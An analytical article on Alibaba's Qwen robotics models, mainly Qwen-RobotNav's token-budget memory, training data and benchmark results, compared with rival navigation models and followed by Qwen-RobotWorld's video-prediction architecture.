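By then, RoboChallenge already had a second version. Emily Chen's report says Table30 v2 has 18 new two-armed tasks, which the organisers used in a competition linked to CVPR, a major computer-vision conference. Submissions ran from 15 April to 15 May 2026, and 96 teams registered. GigaAI's *RoboChallenge Track Guide* describes another contest on the platform, in which a model must follow instructions to perform 30 newly designed tasks.

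On 31 August 2026, 齐 (2026) reported in *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时* that Dexmal had taken first place on a different robot benchmark, RoboDojo.

The Qwen team's technical report gives no score for Table30 v2. A score would be especially informative because the new tasks all use two arms, and Qwen-RobotManip's lead on v1 came from its results on the two-armed robot.

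## How does Qwen-RobotNav decide where to go and what to remember?

Qwen-RobotNav predicts a robot's next eight waypoints from an instruction and selected images from the journey so far. Those images are its main record of where the robot has been, because it doesn't build a map. It keeps more detail from new and forward-facing images than from old or rear-facing ones, and users can change that balance without retraining the model.

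### Why a robot can't keep every image

A robot arm at a table can usually see everything it needs, but a robot moving through a building soon loses sight of what it has passed. Suppose the instruction is "Go past the piano, turn left at the stairs and stop at the second door." By the time the robot reaches the stairs, the piano is no longer in view, so the model needs an earlier image of it to tell that the first step is done.

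When a robot is following a person, by contrast, an image from a minute ago gives almost no information about where the person is now, while small details in the latest image can matter a great deal. To find an object, the robot needs both a long memory and, once the object comes into view, a sharp picture of what is ahead.

Keeping every image would satisfy all these needs, but they add up quickly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model*, put a typical route in RxR, a benchmark for following instructions, at about 122 steps. A robot with four cameras would take 488 images along the way, or about 125,000 tokens at 256 visual tokens per image. Qwen-RobotNav trains with a total of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

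Zhang and colleagues' model, NavFoM, improved as they went from one camera to four but did slightly worse with six. They attribute the drop to the extra views leaving less room for older frames within the fixed total.

NavFoM is Qwen-RobotNav's direct predecessor and has the same lead author. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* wrongly criticises NavFoM for sampling past frames uniformly. NavFoM is more likely to keep recent frames, following a curve modelled on human forgetting. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on RxR, this raised the success rate from 62.4% with uniform sampling to 64.4%, and the gain was larger when they halved the token budget. The Qwen team's broader criticism still applies, since NavFoM uses one rule for every task.

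### From camera images to eight waypoints

Before Qwen-RobotNav processes an image, software resizes it to fit its share of the token budget. Qwen3-VL's vision encoder then divides the image into small patches, and a small network merges neighbouring patches into visual tokens. The encoder accepts images of different sizes, and larger images produce more tokens.

The language backbone processes the visual tokens together with the instruction, and the four-layer output network then computes all eight waypoints at once. A waypoint of (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) places the robot half a metre ahead and 10 cm to the side, turned by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

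In the standard simulator data, an indoor robot moves forward 25 cm or turns 15 degrees at each step, so eight steps cover at most 2 metres. A car needs waypoints much farther apart. To use one output network for both, the team divides each coordinate by a scale factor for its dataset, chosen so that about 99% of the dataset's values fall between −1 and 1. If the factor for a driving dataset were 40 metres, an output of 0.5 would mean 20 metres ahead.

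Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted waypoints, Ŵ, and the recorded ones, W*:

L<sub>trajectory</sub> = ‖Ŵ − W*‖²

This is simpler than the flow matching in Qwen-RobotManip, but a model that averages two good routes can steer into the obstacle between them, as in the bottle example. An instruction often settles which way to go, and new images let the model correct its path. The risk is greater when the robot is searching for an object and either direction would be reasonable.

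### Labels in ordinary words

Image tokens alone don't indicate which camera took an image or when, so Qwen-RobotNav puts written labels between them in the backbone's input. The input starts with "Time step 0", followed by "Front View" and the tokens for that image, then the next camera's name and image tokens, and so on. The next group of images starts with "Time step 1".

NavFoM uses specially trained tokens for the same purpose. They encode the time and the camera's angle as numbers, which two small networks convert into a form the backbone can use. Qwen-RobotNav doesn't need these extra parts because Qwen3-VL has already learned what words such as "front" and "left" mean. The Qwen team also tried labels with angles, such as "right 90 degrees", but direction names worked slightly better.

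Names are less precise, though. Two cameras pointing 30 and 60 degrees to the right could both be called "Front Right", while NavFoM's tokens would distinguish them. This matters little on a robot with four cameras at right angles, but could matter on one with an unusual arrangement.

The prompt also names the type of machine. For driving, it starts with "Imagine you are a car programmed for autonomous driving", while the prompt for an indoor robot has a similar sentence about navigation tasks. According to the team, this helps the model use the right background knowledge, such as traffic rules or the layout of homes.

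The team says supporting a new type of machine, even a drone, requires only a new prompt. But Qwen-RobotNav's waypoints, unlike NavFoM's waypoints for drones, have no height coordinate, so the model can't direct a drone to climb or descend. A new prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model will control an unfamiliar machine well.

### How the model divides its visual tokens

The software first chooses which moments to keep. In "random" mode, it samples frames from the whole journey, and in "latest" mode, it keeps only the most recent ones. It then gives each remaining moment a weight:

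ω<sub>t</sub> = exp(γ · t / (T′ − 1))

Here T′ is the number of moments kept, and t counts them from 0 for the oldest to T′ − 1 for the newest. The setting γ (gamma) controls how strongly the rule favours recent images. All moments have equal weight at γ = 0, while at γ = 2 the newest has about 7.4 times the weight of the oldest. If there is only one moment, its weight is 1.

Each camera also has a weight, w<sub>c</sub>. The front camera usually has the highest because it shows obstacles and open paths ahead, and the rear camera has the lowest. The weight of an image is the product of the two:

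W<sub>t,c</sub> = ω<sub>t</sub> · w<sub>c</sub>

Every image starts with a minimum number of tokens. The software divides the rest of the budget in proportion to the weights. If an image goes over the maximum, the software redistributes the excess among the images still below the maximum, and repeats this until no image is over.

For example, eight moments from four cameras give 32 images. If the budget is 3,072 tokens, with a floor of 4 and a ceiling of 256 per image, the floor uses 128 tokens and leaves 2,944. If γ is 2 and the camera weights are 2 for the front, 1 for each side and 0.5 for the rear, the weights of all 32 images add up to about 120.2.

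The newest front image has a weight of 2 × 7.39 = 14.78. Its share of the remaining budget is 2,944 × 14.78 / 120.2, or about 362 tokens. Adding the floor brings it to 366, which the ceiling cuts to 256. The second-newest front image would get 276 and is also cut to 256. The other 30 images share the 130 tokens this frees up. The table shows the result for four of the eight moments.

| Moment | Front | Each side | Rear |
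|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 56 | 30 | 17 |
| Fourth | 126 | 65 | 34 |
| Seventh | 256 | 148 | 76 |
| Newest | 256 | 195 | 100 |

Dividing the tokens equally would give each image 96. Qwen-RobotNav instead gives the newest front image about 15 times as many pixels as the oldest rear image, making it nearly four times as wide and as tall. The old image may still show that the robot passed a piano, but the text on a sign beside it would probably be unreadable.

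Raising γ leaves fewer tokens for the oldest front image, which gets about 98 at γ = 1, 56 at γ = 2 and 31 at γ = 3 if the other settings are unchanged. The weights have no effect at the start of a journey, because a budget of 3,072 tokens is enough for 12 images at the ceiling. A robot with four cameras therefore keeps its first three sets of images at full detail.

### Does this way of dividing tokens work?

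The Qwen team tested the settings on 500 routes from R2R, another benchmark for following instructions. Raising the budget from 2,048 to 4,608 tokens increased the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 70.8% to 74.6%. Changing γ had a less consistent effect, and the success rate peaked at 72.5% when γ was 3.

Weighting recent images more heavily also increased how often the robot came close enough to the goal at some point on its route, from 78.8% at γ = 0.5 to 82.6% at γ = 3.5. This is a little surprising for a task that is supposed to depend on old landmarks. Perhaps a blurry image is enough to recognise a landmark the robot has already passed, while choosing the next movement takes more detail. Neither test shows whether tracking and object search benefit from different settings, which is the main reason for making the settings adjustable.

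The rule also ignores what is in the images. If a robot waits in front of a blank wall, its newest front view gets the most tokens even though nothing has changed. *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this. Its lead author, Gengze Zhou, was also a project lead on Qwen-RobotNav.

They compare small copies of consecutive images from the same camera and calculate δ, the average difference between their pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. They then multiply each image's weight by 5δ, but never by less than 0.05 or more than 1. If δ is 0.02, the image keeps a tenth of its weight. The first image from each camera keeps its full weight because there is no earlier image to compare it with.

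Zhou and colleagues trained models with their own version of the Qwen rule and with the new one. In models with 8 billion parameters, the new rule raised success rates by 1.6 to 5.7 points across two benchmarks and three mixes of training data. In models with 4 billion, it helped on RxR but made little difference on R2R. These results suggest that the Qwen rule wastes some tokens on images that show nothing new. But pixel differences are only a rough guide to what matters, since a change in lighting can make them large without adding useful information.

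### Why training keeps changing the settings

If Qwen-RobotNav had always trained with the same budget and weights, it might work badly with any others. The team therefore draws new settings at random for every training sample:

| Setting | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Token budget | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| γ | 1 to 3 |
| Weight of the front camera | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Floor per image | 1 to 8 tokens |
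| Ceiling per image | 128 to 256 tokens |
| Choice of frames | "Random" or "latest", equally often |

The other cameras' weights also vary, each within its own range. One sample might have sharp recent images and very blurry old ones, while the next has a more even spread. The model has to predict good waypoints from both, so a user can later choose any combination in these ranges without further training. The team says the model also tolerates settings moderately outside them, but weighting old and new images equally (γ = 0) is outside the range.

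A user, or a planner acting for the user, also chooses one of four task modes. All four use the same model, and the user can switch between them during a journey.

| Mode | What the robot has to do | Memory that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| VLN | Follow a route described in words | Frames from the whole journey |
| PointNav | Reach a given position | Mostly recent frames when the target is near |
| ObjNav | Find an object | A large budget and frames from the whole journey |
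| Tracking | Follow a moving person | A smaller budget and only the latest frames |

The team suggests these memory settings, but the mode doesn't determine them. In the search for a misplaced mug, for example, a planner could start in ObjNav mode with a long history, then switch to PointNav with more weight on recent images once the mug came into view. The planner would normally change only the budget, γ and the choice of frames, and leave the camera weights, floor and ceiling at the robot's defaults.

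### What the 15.6 million training samples contain

Most of the training samples pair images and a task with the next eight waypoints. About one in seven is a question, description or other language task.

| Type of data | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Following a route | 5.63 million | 36% |
| Reaching a given point | 0.98 million | 6% |
| Searching for an object | 2.0 million | 13% |
| Tracking a person | 1.49 million | 10% |
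| Driving | about 3.2 million | 21% |
| Generated video | 40,000 | 0.3% |
| Language and images | about 2.2 million | 14% |

Each sample is one moment of a journey, so the data is less varied than these figures suggest. The route-following data comes from about 30,000 recorded routes in 3D scans of buildings, roughly 10,000 from R2R and 20,000 from RxR. The team turned them into 5.63 million samples by using every step, different camera arrangements, reworded instructions and edited images. They edited the images with Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, which made the simulator's pictures look more like photographs without changing the layout of the room.

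The robot also stays on the correct path in these route-following samples, so few show it recovering from a wrong turn. Zhou and colleagues added journeys in which the robot had strayed, and they labelled each position with the shortest way to the goal. They didn't separately measure how much this helped.

The training data for reaching a point ranges from nearly straight walks to routes of 6 to 10 metres around walls and furniture. It also includes 62,000 samples with simple commands, such as "Turn left 90 degrees". In the last 1.5 metres before a goal, the recorded steps get shorter so that the model learns to slow down.

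The tracking data comes from a simulator with hundreds of digital people. It includes only episodes without distractors (people who could be confused with the target), so the model gets little practice telling similar people apart.

Driving samples come from nuScenes and OpenScene, two public collections of recordings from real cars. The same drive can appear several times with different information: one version may include the car's speed and recent path, while another has only the camera images. This prepares the model for missing information, but it also means there are fewer than 3.2 million separate driving situations.

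### Teaching a robot to search

The Qwen team generates paths with detours and dead ends as examples of how to search for an object. The shortest path would be a poor example, because the robot would already have to know where the object was to follow it.

The software starts with an overhead map of the building and marks where a robot can move. It then shrinks the open areas to thin lines, called a skeleton, that run through the middle of rooms and corridors. After removing very short branches, the software picks a random start and goal.

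The simulated robot follows the lines and chooses a random branch at each junction. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another branch until it finds the one with the goal. The software smooths the path into a curve and divides it into 25 cm steps. Because the lines run through the middle of open areas, the path stays away from walls.

Once the path is complete, the robot turns in a random direction, and a vision-language model chooses a target object by naming something prominent and reachable in the image, such as a lamp. The object's name goes into an instruction such as "find and reach the lamp". If the vision-language model finds nothing suitable, the team discards the path. Choosing targets this way gives Qwen-RobotNav a wider range of objects than a fixed list would.

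The method teaches the model to explore and backtrack, but its paths take branches at random, regardless of which object the robot is looking for. They therefore can't show the model how to use the object as a clue at a junction, as a person does when looking for a pillow in the bedroom first. The random choices also create the averaging problem described earlier, because two nearly identical samples can have the robot turn in opposite directions. The team says the paths encourage thorough room-by-room searches, which find more objects but make the routes longer.

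### Making navigation data from generated video

Simulated buildings rarely contain realistic crowds, parks or shopping centres. To add such scenes, the team built an automatic pipeline for making training samples from AI-generated video:

1. A language model writes a description of a first-person video and a matching instruction for the robot. The descriptions cover 12 kinds of places, such as hospitals and streets, and seven kinds of difficulty, such as a target that disappears and comes back.
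2. A video generator turns the description into a clip of about five seconds.
3. A vision-language model checks the clip. For example, the camera has to follow the instruction without going through obstacles, and a person being tracked has to keep the same appearance.
4. Another model estimates how the camera moved. The software converts this into a path on the ground, with a position and heading for each frame.
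5. A final filter removes paths with sudden jumps, violent shaking or almost no movement.

The pipeline estimates a path from images, whereas a simulator starts with an exact path and renders the images from it. The filters can remove obvious errors, but a smooth path can still have the wrong length. The pipeline's 40,000 samples are also too small a part of the training data to explain much of the model's performance. The pipeline is interesting mainly as a way to add places that nobody has modeled in 3D.

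### Language data and the cost of training

About 1 million of the language samples help the model keep its general skills, such as answering questions about pictures and locating objects in them. Training weights the language and waypoint errors equally, whereas Qwen-RobotManip's training gives the language error much less weight.

Another 873,000 samples concern navigation directly. In some of them, the model must summarise the journey, describe the current views, identify which parts of the instruction are complete and explain the next action. A vision-language model wrote these answers with the correct action in its prompt, so they explain an action that was already known. A further 362,000 samples present navigation as multiple-choice questions, in which the model chooses its next position from options marked in the images.

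Training the 8-billion-parameter version took 2,816 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about $8,400 at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour. NavFoM, which has a 7-billion-parameter language model, took 4,032 H100-hours, using 56 chips for about three days. The low figure for Qwen-RobotNav depends on starting from Qwen3-VL, and it excludes the computing used to train that much more general model.

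## How well does Qwen-RobotNav navigate, alone and under a planner?

In simulated buildings it didn't train on, Qwen-RobotNav follows a written route to its goal about three times in four. It finds named objects about as often, though it takes long paths. Its high driving score comes from a test in which the other traffic can't react to the car. With a planner directing it, it can also explore a building and answer questions about it. Newer models score higher on one of its two main route-following tests and on tracking people.

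### Following a written route

VLN-CE is a pair of simulated tests, R2R and RxR, set in 3D scans of real buildings. The robot gets an instruction such as "Enter the open space, then go through the door on the right" and must stop within 3 metres of the goal. RxR has longer routes and more detailed instructions. *GlanceNav* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,839 test routes in R2R and 3,669 with English instructions in RxR.

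With four cameras, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-RobotNav succeeded on 72.1% of R2R routes and 76.5% of RxR routes. Its route-following data did not include the test buildings, but 5.6 million of its training samples came from R2R and RxR, so it had already trained in the same simulator and on instructions in the same style.

Three metres is a generous margin, well beyond the reach of a robot's arm. The robot came that close to the goal at some point on 78.5% of R2R routes, but on 6.4% of all routes it did so and then stopped more than 3 metres away.

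A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), penalises detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S<sub>i</sub> × ℓ<sub>i</sub> / max(p<sub>i</sub>, ℓ<sub>i</sub>)

For each of the N routes, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the robot's path. A robot that walks 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.5. Qwen-RobotNav's SPL on R2R was 66.6%. Dividing this by its success rate gives 0.92, so its successful routes were nearly as short as possible.

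The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* emphasises that the model beats its predecessor, NavFoM, by 10.4 points on R2R and 12.1 on RxR. The strongest competing model in the same table, OmniNav, scores 69.5% on R2R and 73.6% on RxR, less than 3 points behind Qwen-RobotNav on each test.

With only a front camera, the 8-billion-parameter version's scores fell to 65.7% and, on RxR, 73.4%. The team puts its RxR score 12 points ahead of the best earlier single-camera model, DualVLN. But its table omits CorrectNav, a 2025 model that scored 69.3% according to Dao and colleagues, which would reduce the lead to about 4 points.

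VLNVerse, one of two other tests with more realistic robot movement, uses a physics engine, whereas some older simulators let the robot jump from place to place. Qwen-RobotNav succeeded on 63.8% of routes with step-by-step instructions and 46.6% with brief ones, compared with 51.6% and 38.0% for NavFoM. These results are good evidence of generalisation, because the team didn't list VLNVerse among its training data.

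VLN-PE tests models on R2R routes using a physically simulated robot that can fall over. Qwen-RobotNav succeeded on 65.5% of the routes, about 5 percentage points more than InternVLA-N1, the next-best model. However, the robot fell in about 4% of attempts with Qwen-RobotNav, compared with 0.45% with InternVLA-N1. The team doesn't discuss the falls.

### Finding objects and following people

In object search, the robot gets the name of an object but no route. On HM3Dv2, a set of scanned homes, the 4-billion-parameter version found the object in 75.6% of attempts. Its SPL (success weighted by path length) was 30.6%, so on successful searches the shortest path was on average about 40% as long as the one the robot took. Some detours are unavoidable in a search, but Uni-NaVid had a higher SPL, 37.1%, with a slightly lower success rate, 73.7%.

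Uni-NaVid's results come from the first version of HM3D, which has fewer scenes and different object labels than the second. The Qwen team argues that the second version is harder, but the two models weren't scored on the same version, so the 1.9-point lead means little. The technical report also doesn't state whether the team excluded the test homes from its object-search data, some of which came from HM3D scans.

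HM3D-OVON tests whether a robot can find objects outside a fixed list of categories. With one camera, the 4-billion-parameter version found 57.7% of objects from familiar categories, 60.1% when the test used synonyms for those categories, and 53.1% from unfamiliar categories. ABot-N0, a model from Alibaba's mapping business Amap, scored 55.3%, 55.4% and 54.0% with cameras covering all directions. Qwen-RobotNav's small drop on unfamiliar categories suggests that it can use much of what its backbone had already learned about objects.

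EVT-Bench tests whether a robot can follow a person through a crowded building. The tracking rate is the share of time the robot keeps its target in sight at a suitable distance, and the success rate depends on whether it is still doing so at the end. The table gives results in percent for following a single person with one camera.

| Model | Tracking rate | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
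| TrackVLA++ | 81.0 | 86.0 | 2.1 |
| NavFoM | 80.5 | 85.0 | not reported |
| ABot-N0 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 90.0 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 89.7 | 78.6 | 5.7 |

Qwen-RobotNav had the highest tracking rate but the lowest success rate of these models. The Qwen team suggests that training on many tasks made it less specialised than its rivals. That can't be the whole explanation, because NavFoM and ABot-N0 also train on many navigation tasks. Qwen-RobotNav had also been trained on this kind of test, since all of its tracking samples came from the same category of EVT-Bench task.

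### How far does the driving score depend on replayed traffic?

NAVSIM consists of recordings of real drives. The model receives the camera images from one moment and plans the next few seconds. Software then moves a simulated car along that plan while the other road users do what they did in the recording, so a van won't react if the car cuts in front of it.

The result is a score called PDMS. For each scene, it is:

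PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. The score multiplies the other measures by these two, so leaving the road brings it to zero. EP measures the car's progress, TTC whether it keeps a safe time gap, and C comfort. Recorded human drivers score 94.8 out of 100.

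With the car's true positions from the previous three frames in its prompt, Qwen-RobotNav-4B scored 91.4, slightly above the 91.1 of ReflectDrive, a specialised driving model. Without those positions, both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions scored 79.5, below every other trained model in the table except a small network that receives only the car's own motion. The table doesn't show which rivals also had position data.

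A real car can measure its own movement, so it is fair to give the model past positions. In NAVSIM, however, those positions come from a human driver, so a model gains an advantage by smoothly continuing a competent driver's path. On the road, it would have to continue its own path, including any mistakes.

AlpaSim tests this more directly, because the model drives for longer and its earlier movements determine what its cameras see next. In 920 scenarios, the 8-billion-parameter version was at fault in a close encounter in 22% and left the road in 27%. The rates for Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1-10B were 4% and 16%. Qwen-RobotNav was not trained on AlpaSim, so the scenes differed from NAVSIM's as well as the test method. Even so, these failure rates are far too high for a car, and the model's NAVSIM score of 91.4 doesn't reflect them.

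NAVSIM is also close to the training data. It draws its drives from OpenScene, which supplied nearly all of Qwen-RobotNav's driving samples.

### Is the bigger model better?

The technical report says performance improves as the model grows from 2 to 8 billion parameters, but its results tables contain no scores for the 2-billion version. The other two versions score similarly, and neither is better on every measure. All scores in the table are percentages except PDMS and AlpaSim.

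| Test | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| R2R, four cameras | 69.5 | 72.1 |
| R2R, one camera | 66.9 | 65.7 |
| RxR, four cameras | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| RxR, one camera | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| VLNVerse, brief instructions | 41.3 | 46.6 |
| VLN-PE | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| HM3Dv2 object search | 75.6 | 71.2 |
| MP3D object search | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| EVT-Bench tracking rate | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| NAVSIM (PDMS) | 91.4 | 90.9 |
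| AlpaSim score | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The larger version was better mainly at interpreting instructions, with the biggest gains on VLNVerse's brief instructions and on VLN-PE. The smaller one found more objects, although the larger one took shorter paths to them. A developer whose robot mostly searches for objects or follows people would have little reason to use the larger version.

Adding training data helped more consistently. As the team increased the share of navigation data used from 12.5% to 100%, scores rose clearly for following instructions and driving, while tracking scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

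The team reports no direct test of two of its explanations. It says training on several tasks together builds spatial skills that carry over between tasks, but it reports no comparison with models trained on a single task. It also says vision-language data stops the model from turning into a "reactive action-sequence mapper", but it gives no scores for a version trained without this data. The second explanation is plausible, because leaving out such data did hurt Qwen-RobotManip.

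### Looking for a mug with a planner

Qwen-RobotNav can search a kitchen, but in the Qwen team's two-level system, a planner, Qwen3.6-Plus, decides which room to try next. The planner sends Qwen-RobotNav an instruction, a task mode and memory settings with each call. The planner can also call separate tools that detect objects or describe a scene.

A connecting program, which the team calls a harness, writes a short record of each completed journey. The record describes what the robot tried, where it went and what it saw, and lists a few key images by number. The planner can retrieve those images later, so it doesn't need to keep the whole video in its context.

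The team illustrates this with a search for a mug. The first call has the instruction "Search the kitchen area for a mug" and uses object-search mode, for which the team recommends a long memory. The robot checks the countertop and the dining table. The record contains mentions of a sink and a round table, the outcome "target not found", and references to images 18 and 31.

The planner also keeps an evidence notebook of conclusions it will need after older messages drop out of its context. At step 47, the entry records that the kitchen has been searched and that a corridor shelf, visible in image 12, is still a possible place.

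The team's example ends there, but the search could continue like this. The planner retrieves image 12 and runs the object detector on it, which finds something that might be a mug. The second call therefore uses route-following mode, with the instruction "Go back to the corridor and stop in front of the shelf." This call needs images from the whole journey because the robot has to recognise the way back.

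Once the object is in view, a third call with a smaller budget and only the latest images sends the robot closer. If the object turns out to be a pencil pot, the planner records that and moves on to another room. The notebook keeps earlier versions of its entries, so the planner can trace a wrong conclusion to the images it was based on.

This arrangement depends on accurate records. If the robot overlooks a mug behind the kettle, the notebook will list the kitchen as searched, and the planner may not send the robot back there until it has searched everywhere else.

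### How much of the question-answering gain comes from navigation?

The main test of the combined system is embodied question answering, in which a robot explores a simulated building to answer a question about it. The HM-EQA and MT-HM3D benchmarks measure the share of correct answers, while EXPRESS-Bench uses a language model to grade each answer. The table compares the Qwen system, with each of two planners, to FAST-EQA, the best earlier system on all three benchmarks.

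| Test | FAST-EQA | Qwen3.5-Plus as planner | Qwen3.6-Plus as planner | Gain over FAST-EQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM-EQA | 69.2 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 7.5 points (10.8%) |
| MT-HM3D | 50.5 | 52.1 | 54.4 | 3.9 points (7.7%) |
| EXPRESS-Bench | 68.7 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 10.6 points (15.4%) |

The technical report's headline gains of 10.8% on HM-EQA and 15.4% on EXPRESS-Bench are relative increases. Its introduction also reports a 10.4% gain over NavFoM on R2R, but that figure is in percentage points. A reader who took all three as percentage points would overestimate the question-answering gains by nearly half.

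The claim of 77% fewer steps needs a similar qualification, because it is relative to FAST-EQA, the most accurate earlier system but also the slowest. On HM-EQA, the system's normalised step count was 0.15, compared with 0.65 for FAST-EQA and 0.20 for Graph-EQA, the quickest earlier system. The reduction relative to Graph-EQA was 25%. On MT-HM3D, the system took 63% fewer steps than FAST-EQA.

The planner is responsible for some of the improvement. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Qwen3.6-Plus, with the same navigation model, added 2.6 points on HM-EQA, 2.3 on MT-HM3D and 1.6 on EXPRESS-Bench. The system also beat FAST-EQA with the older planner, but some of that lead may come from Qwen3.5-Plus being better at answering questions than FAST-EQA's language model. The team doesn't report a test that keeps the planner and swaps in another navigation model, which would be needed to measure Qwen-RobotNav's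 contribution.

### What did the robots do outside the simulator?

The team ran Qwen-RobotNav on the four-legged Unitree Go2 in an exhibition hall with mock living rooms and medical rooms. Following only written instructions, the robot went from a living room to a medical room 21.78 metres away. The team then told it to walk backwards, and it returned to roughly where it started.

In an apartment, the robot stopped at the nightstand on the correct side of a bed. In another run, it followed an instruction to turn around before leaving for the living room, even though a direct path would have been shorter. The team shows four such examples.

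The search for the green umbrella was the longest demonstration and the only one to use the planner. The user didn't say where the coffee shop was. The planner had the robot follow a corridor, used an Alibaba logo along the way to locate the robot, and recognised the shop after more than 20 planning turns. The robot then found an umbrella there.

The team doesn't report how many attempts it made at any of these tasks or how many failed. It also gives no measured distance between the robot's start and end points in the exhibition hall. The demonstrations show that the model can work on a physical robot in an unfamiliar place, but not how often it does.

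### Who leads now?

The French company Mistral AI launched Robostral Navigate on 8 July 2026, three weeks after Qwen-Robot, as Reuters reported in *Mistral launches first robotics model in physical AI push* (2026). The model has 8 billion parameters and uses one ordinary camera. At launch, Mistral AI gave its R2R success rate as 76.6%. *Robostral Navigate* (2026), a later paper by Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, puts it at 77.4%. That is 5.3 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-RobotNav with four cameras, and 11.7 points higher than the same version with one.

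Robostral Navigate chooses its next waypoint by pointing to a spot in the camera image, or by outputting a distance and a turn if the waypoint is out of view. Pointing works much the same way for tall and short robots, whereas Qwen-RobotNav always gives its waypoints as distances in metres.

Robostral Navigate's training also differs. The model learned first from 2.4 million simulated journeys, then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward that depends on the result. The closer the robot finished to the goal, the higher the reward, but the reward stopped rising within 2 metres, so the robot gained nothing by edging closer when it should have stopped. Reinforcement learning raised the R2R score from 73.4% to 77.4% and the RxR score from 71.2% to 75.1%.

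Two details make the R2R result a little less impressive. The simulator's own pathfinder moved the robot between waypoints, so the test didn't cover the part of Mistral's system that steers around obstacles. The reported score was also the highest the model reached on the test routes during reinforcement learning, and picking the best of several scores tends to overstate performance slightly.

GlanceNav, which Dao and colleagues published in November 2026, also learns from its own mistakes. When the robot drifts away from the goal in training, the software rewinds to the robot's closest point to the goal. An expert program makes a few moves, and the model continues from there. The model then learns from whether the new attempt is better. GlanceNav scored 52.4% on R2R after training on correct routes alone, 63.7% after a first round of corrections, and 71.9% after the rewinding stage.

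GlanceNav, which has 4 billion parameters and trained on only about 31,000 routes, all from R2R and RxR, beat the 4-billion version of Qwen-RobotNav with one camera by 5 points on R2R and 2.3 on RxR. In Qwen-RobotNav's route-following data, the robot almost always stays on the correct path, and the results from Mistral and GlanceNav suggest that this is a weakness.

The table gives success rates in percent. RepresentNav is a 4-billion-parameter model that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *See What I Need, Dream What I Want*. The figures for Efficient-VLN come from Dao and colleagues.

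| Model | Cameras | R2R | RxR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robostral Navigate | 1 | 77.4 | 75.1 |
| Efficient-VLN | 1 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 4 | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| GlanceNav | 1 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| RepresentNav | 4 | 71.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 1 | 65.7 | 73.4 |

Robostral Navigate is clearly ahead on R2R. Qwen-RobotNav has the highest RxR score here, but with about 3,700 routes, chance could explain its leads of 0.9 points over Efficient-VLN and 1.4 over Robostral Navigate. It also needs four cameras to reach that score. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) reports 81.0% on RxR, but from only 100 routes. The 95% interval is about 72% to 88%, so that result doesn't establish a lead.

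RepresentNav now follows people better than Qwen-RobotNav. With one camera on EVT-Bench, it had a tracking rate of 92.7%, a success rate of 87.1% and a collision rate of 4.6%, all better than either version of Qwen-RobotNav. It also scored 83.8% on following VLNVerse's step-by-step instructions, 20 points higher than Qwen-RobotNav, but that comparison is less fair because RepresentNav trained on half a million VLNVerse samples.

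## How does Qwen-RobotWorld predict the result of an action?

Qwen-RobotWorld takes an image and a written description of an action, and predicts the result as a video. Because the action is described in words, one model can cover arms, cars and mobile robots despite their different controls. This makes the instructions less precise, since a sentence rarely specifies how hard or how fast a robot should push. Other software still has to turn the video into movements.

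### From a sentence to a video

Suppose the image shows a cup in the middle of a table and the instruction is "Push the cup to the edge of the table." Qwen2.5-VL converts the instruction into tokens. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* describes it encoding only text, although it can also process images. A small network called a connector then adapts the tokens for the video generator.

The image goes through a separate encoder, Wan-VAE, which comes from Alibaba's Wan family of video models. One part (54 million parameters) compresses frames into smaller grids of numbers, and the other (73 million) turns grids back into frames. Generating compressed frames takes far less computing than generating every pixel.

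The generator can handle up to 48,360 video tokens at once. The Qwen team doesn't say how long a clip that allows. If the encoder shrinks frames eightfold in each direction and fourfold in time, and each token covers a two-by-two patch of the result, which are common settings, the limit exactly fits 121 frames of 832 by 480 pixels. That would be about five seconds at 24 frames per second.

The generator is a double-stream diffusion transformer with 60 blocks. One stream holds the instruction tokens and the other the video tokens, and each has its own parameters. In every block, the streams exchange information through joint attention, which lets any token draw on all the tokens in both streams. In Qwen-RobotManip, by contrast, information flows only from the backbone to the movement tokens.

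The two-way exchange is useful because the text encoder works without the image. The token for "cup" initially has no link to the particular cup on the table, but the video tokens can provide one. The text tokens can also add information about the cup's intended movement and destination to the video tokens that show it.

The technical report says the network has 20 billion parameters, which is consistent with its other reported sizes. Each of the 60 blocks has 24 attention heads that use 128 numbers each, or 3,072 numbers per token. In the usual design for this kind of network, a block with two streams of that width has about 340 million parameters, so 60 blocks have about 20.4 billion.

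Qwen-RobotWorld learns by flow matching, as Qwen-RobotManip does, but it turns noise into compressed video instead of movements. The first frame stays free of noise, so the network always has a clean picture of the starting scene, and training ignores any error in that frame. To make a new video, the model starts with the real first frame and noise for all the later ones.

### How the Qwen team put actions into words

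The training set, which the team calls Embodied World Knowledge, has about 8.6 million pairs of video and text. About 6 million of them show robots, human hands, vehicles or journeys through buildings. (The technical report's detailed breakdown contradicts a passage that counts all 8.6 million as embodied data.) The table's last column gives each type's approximate share of the samples in the second stage of training, calculated from the team's sampling weights.

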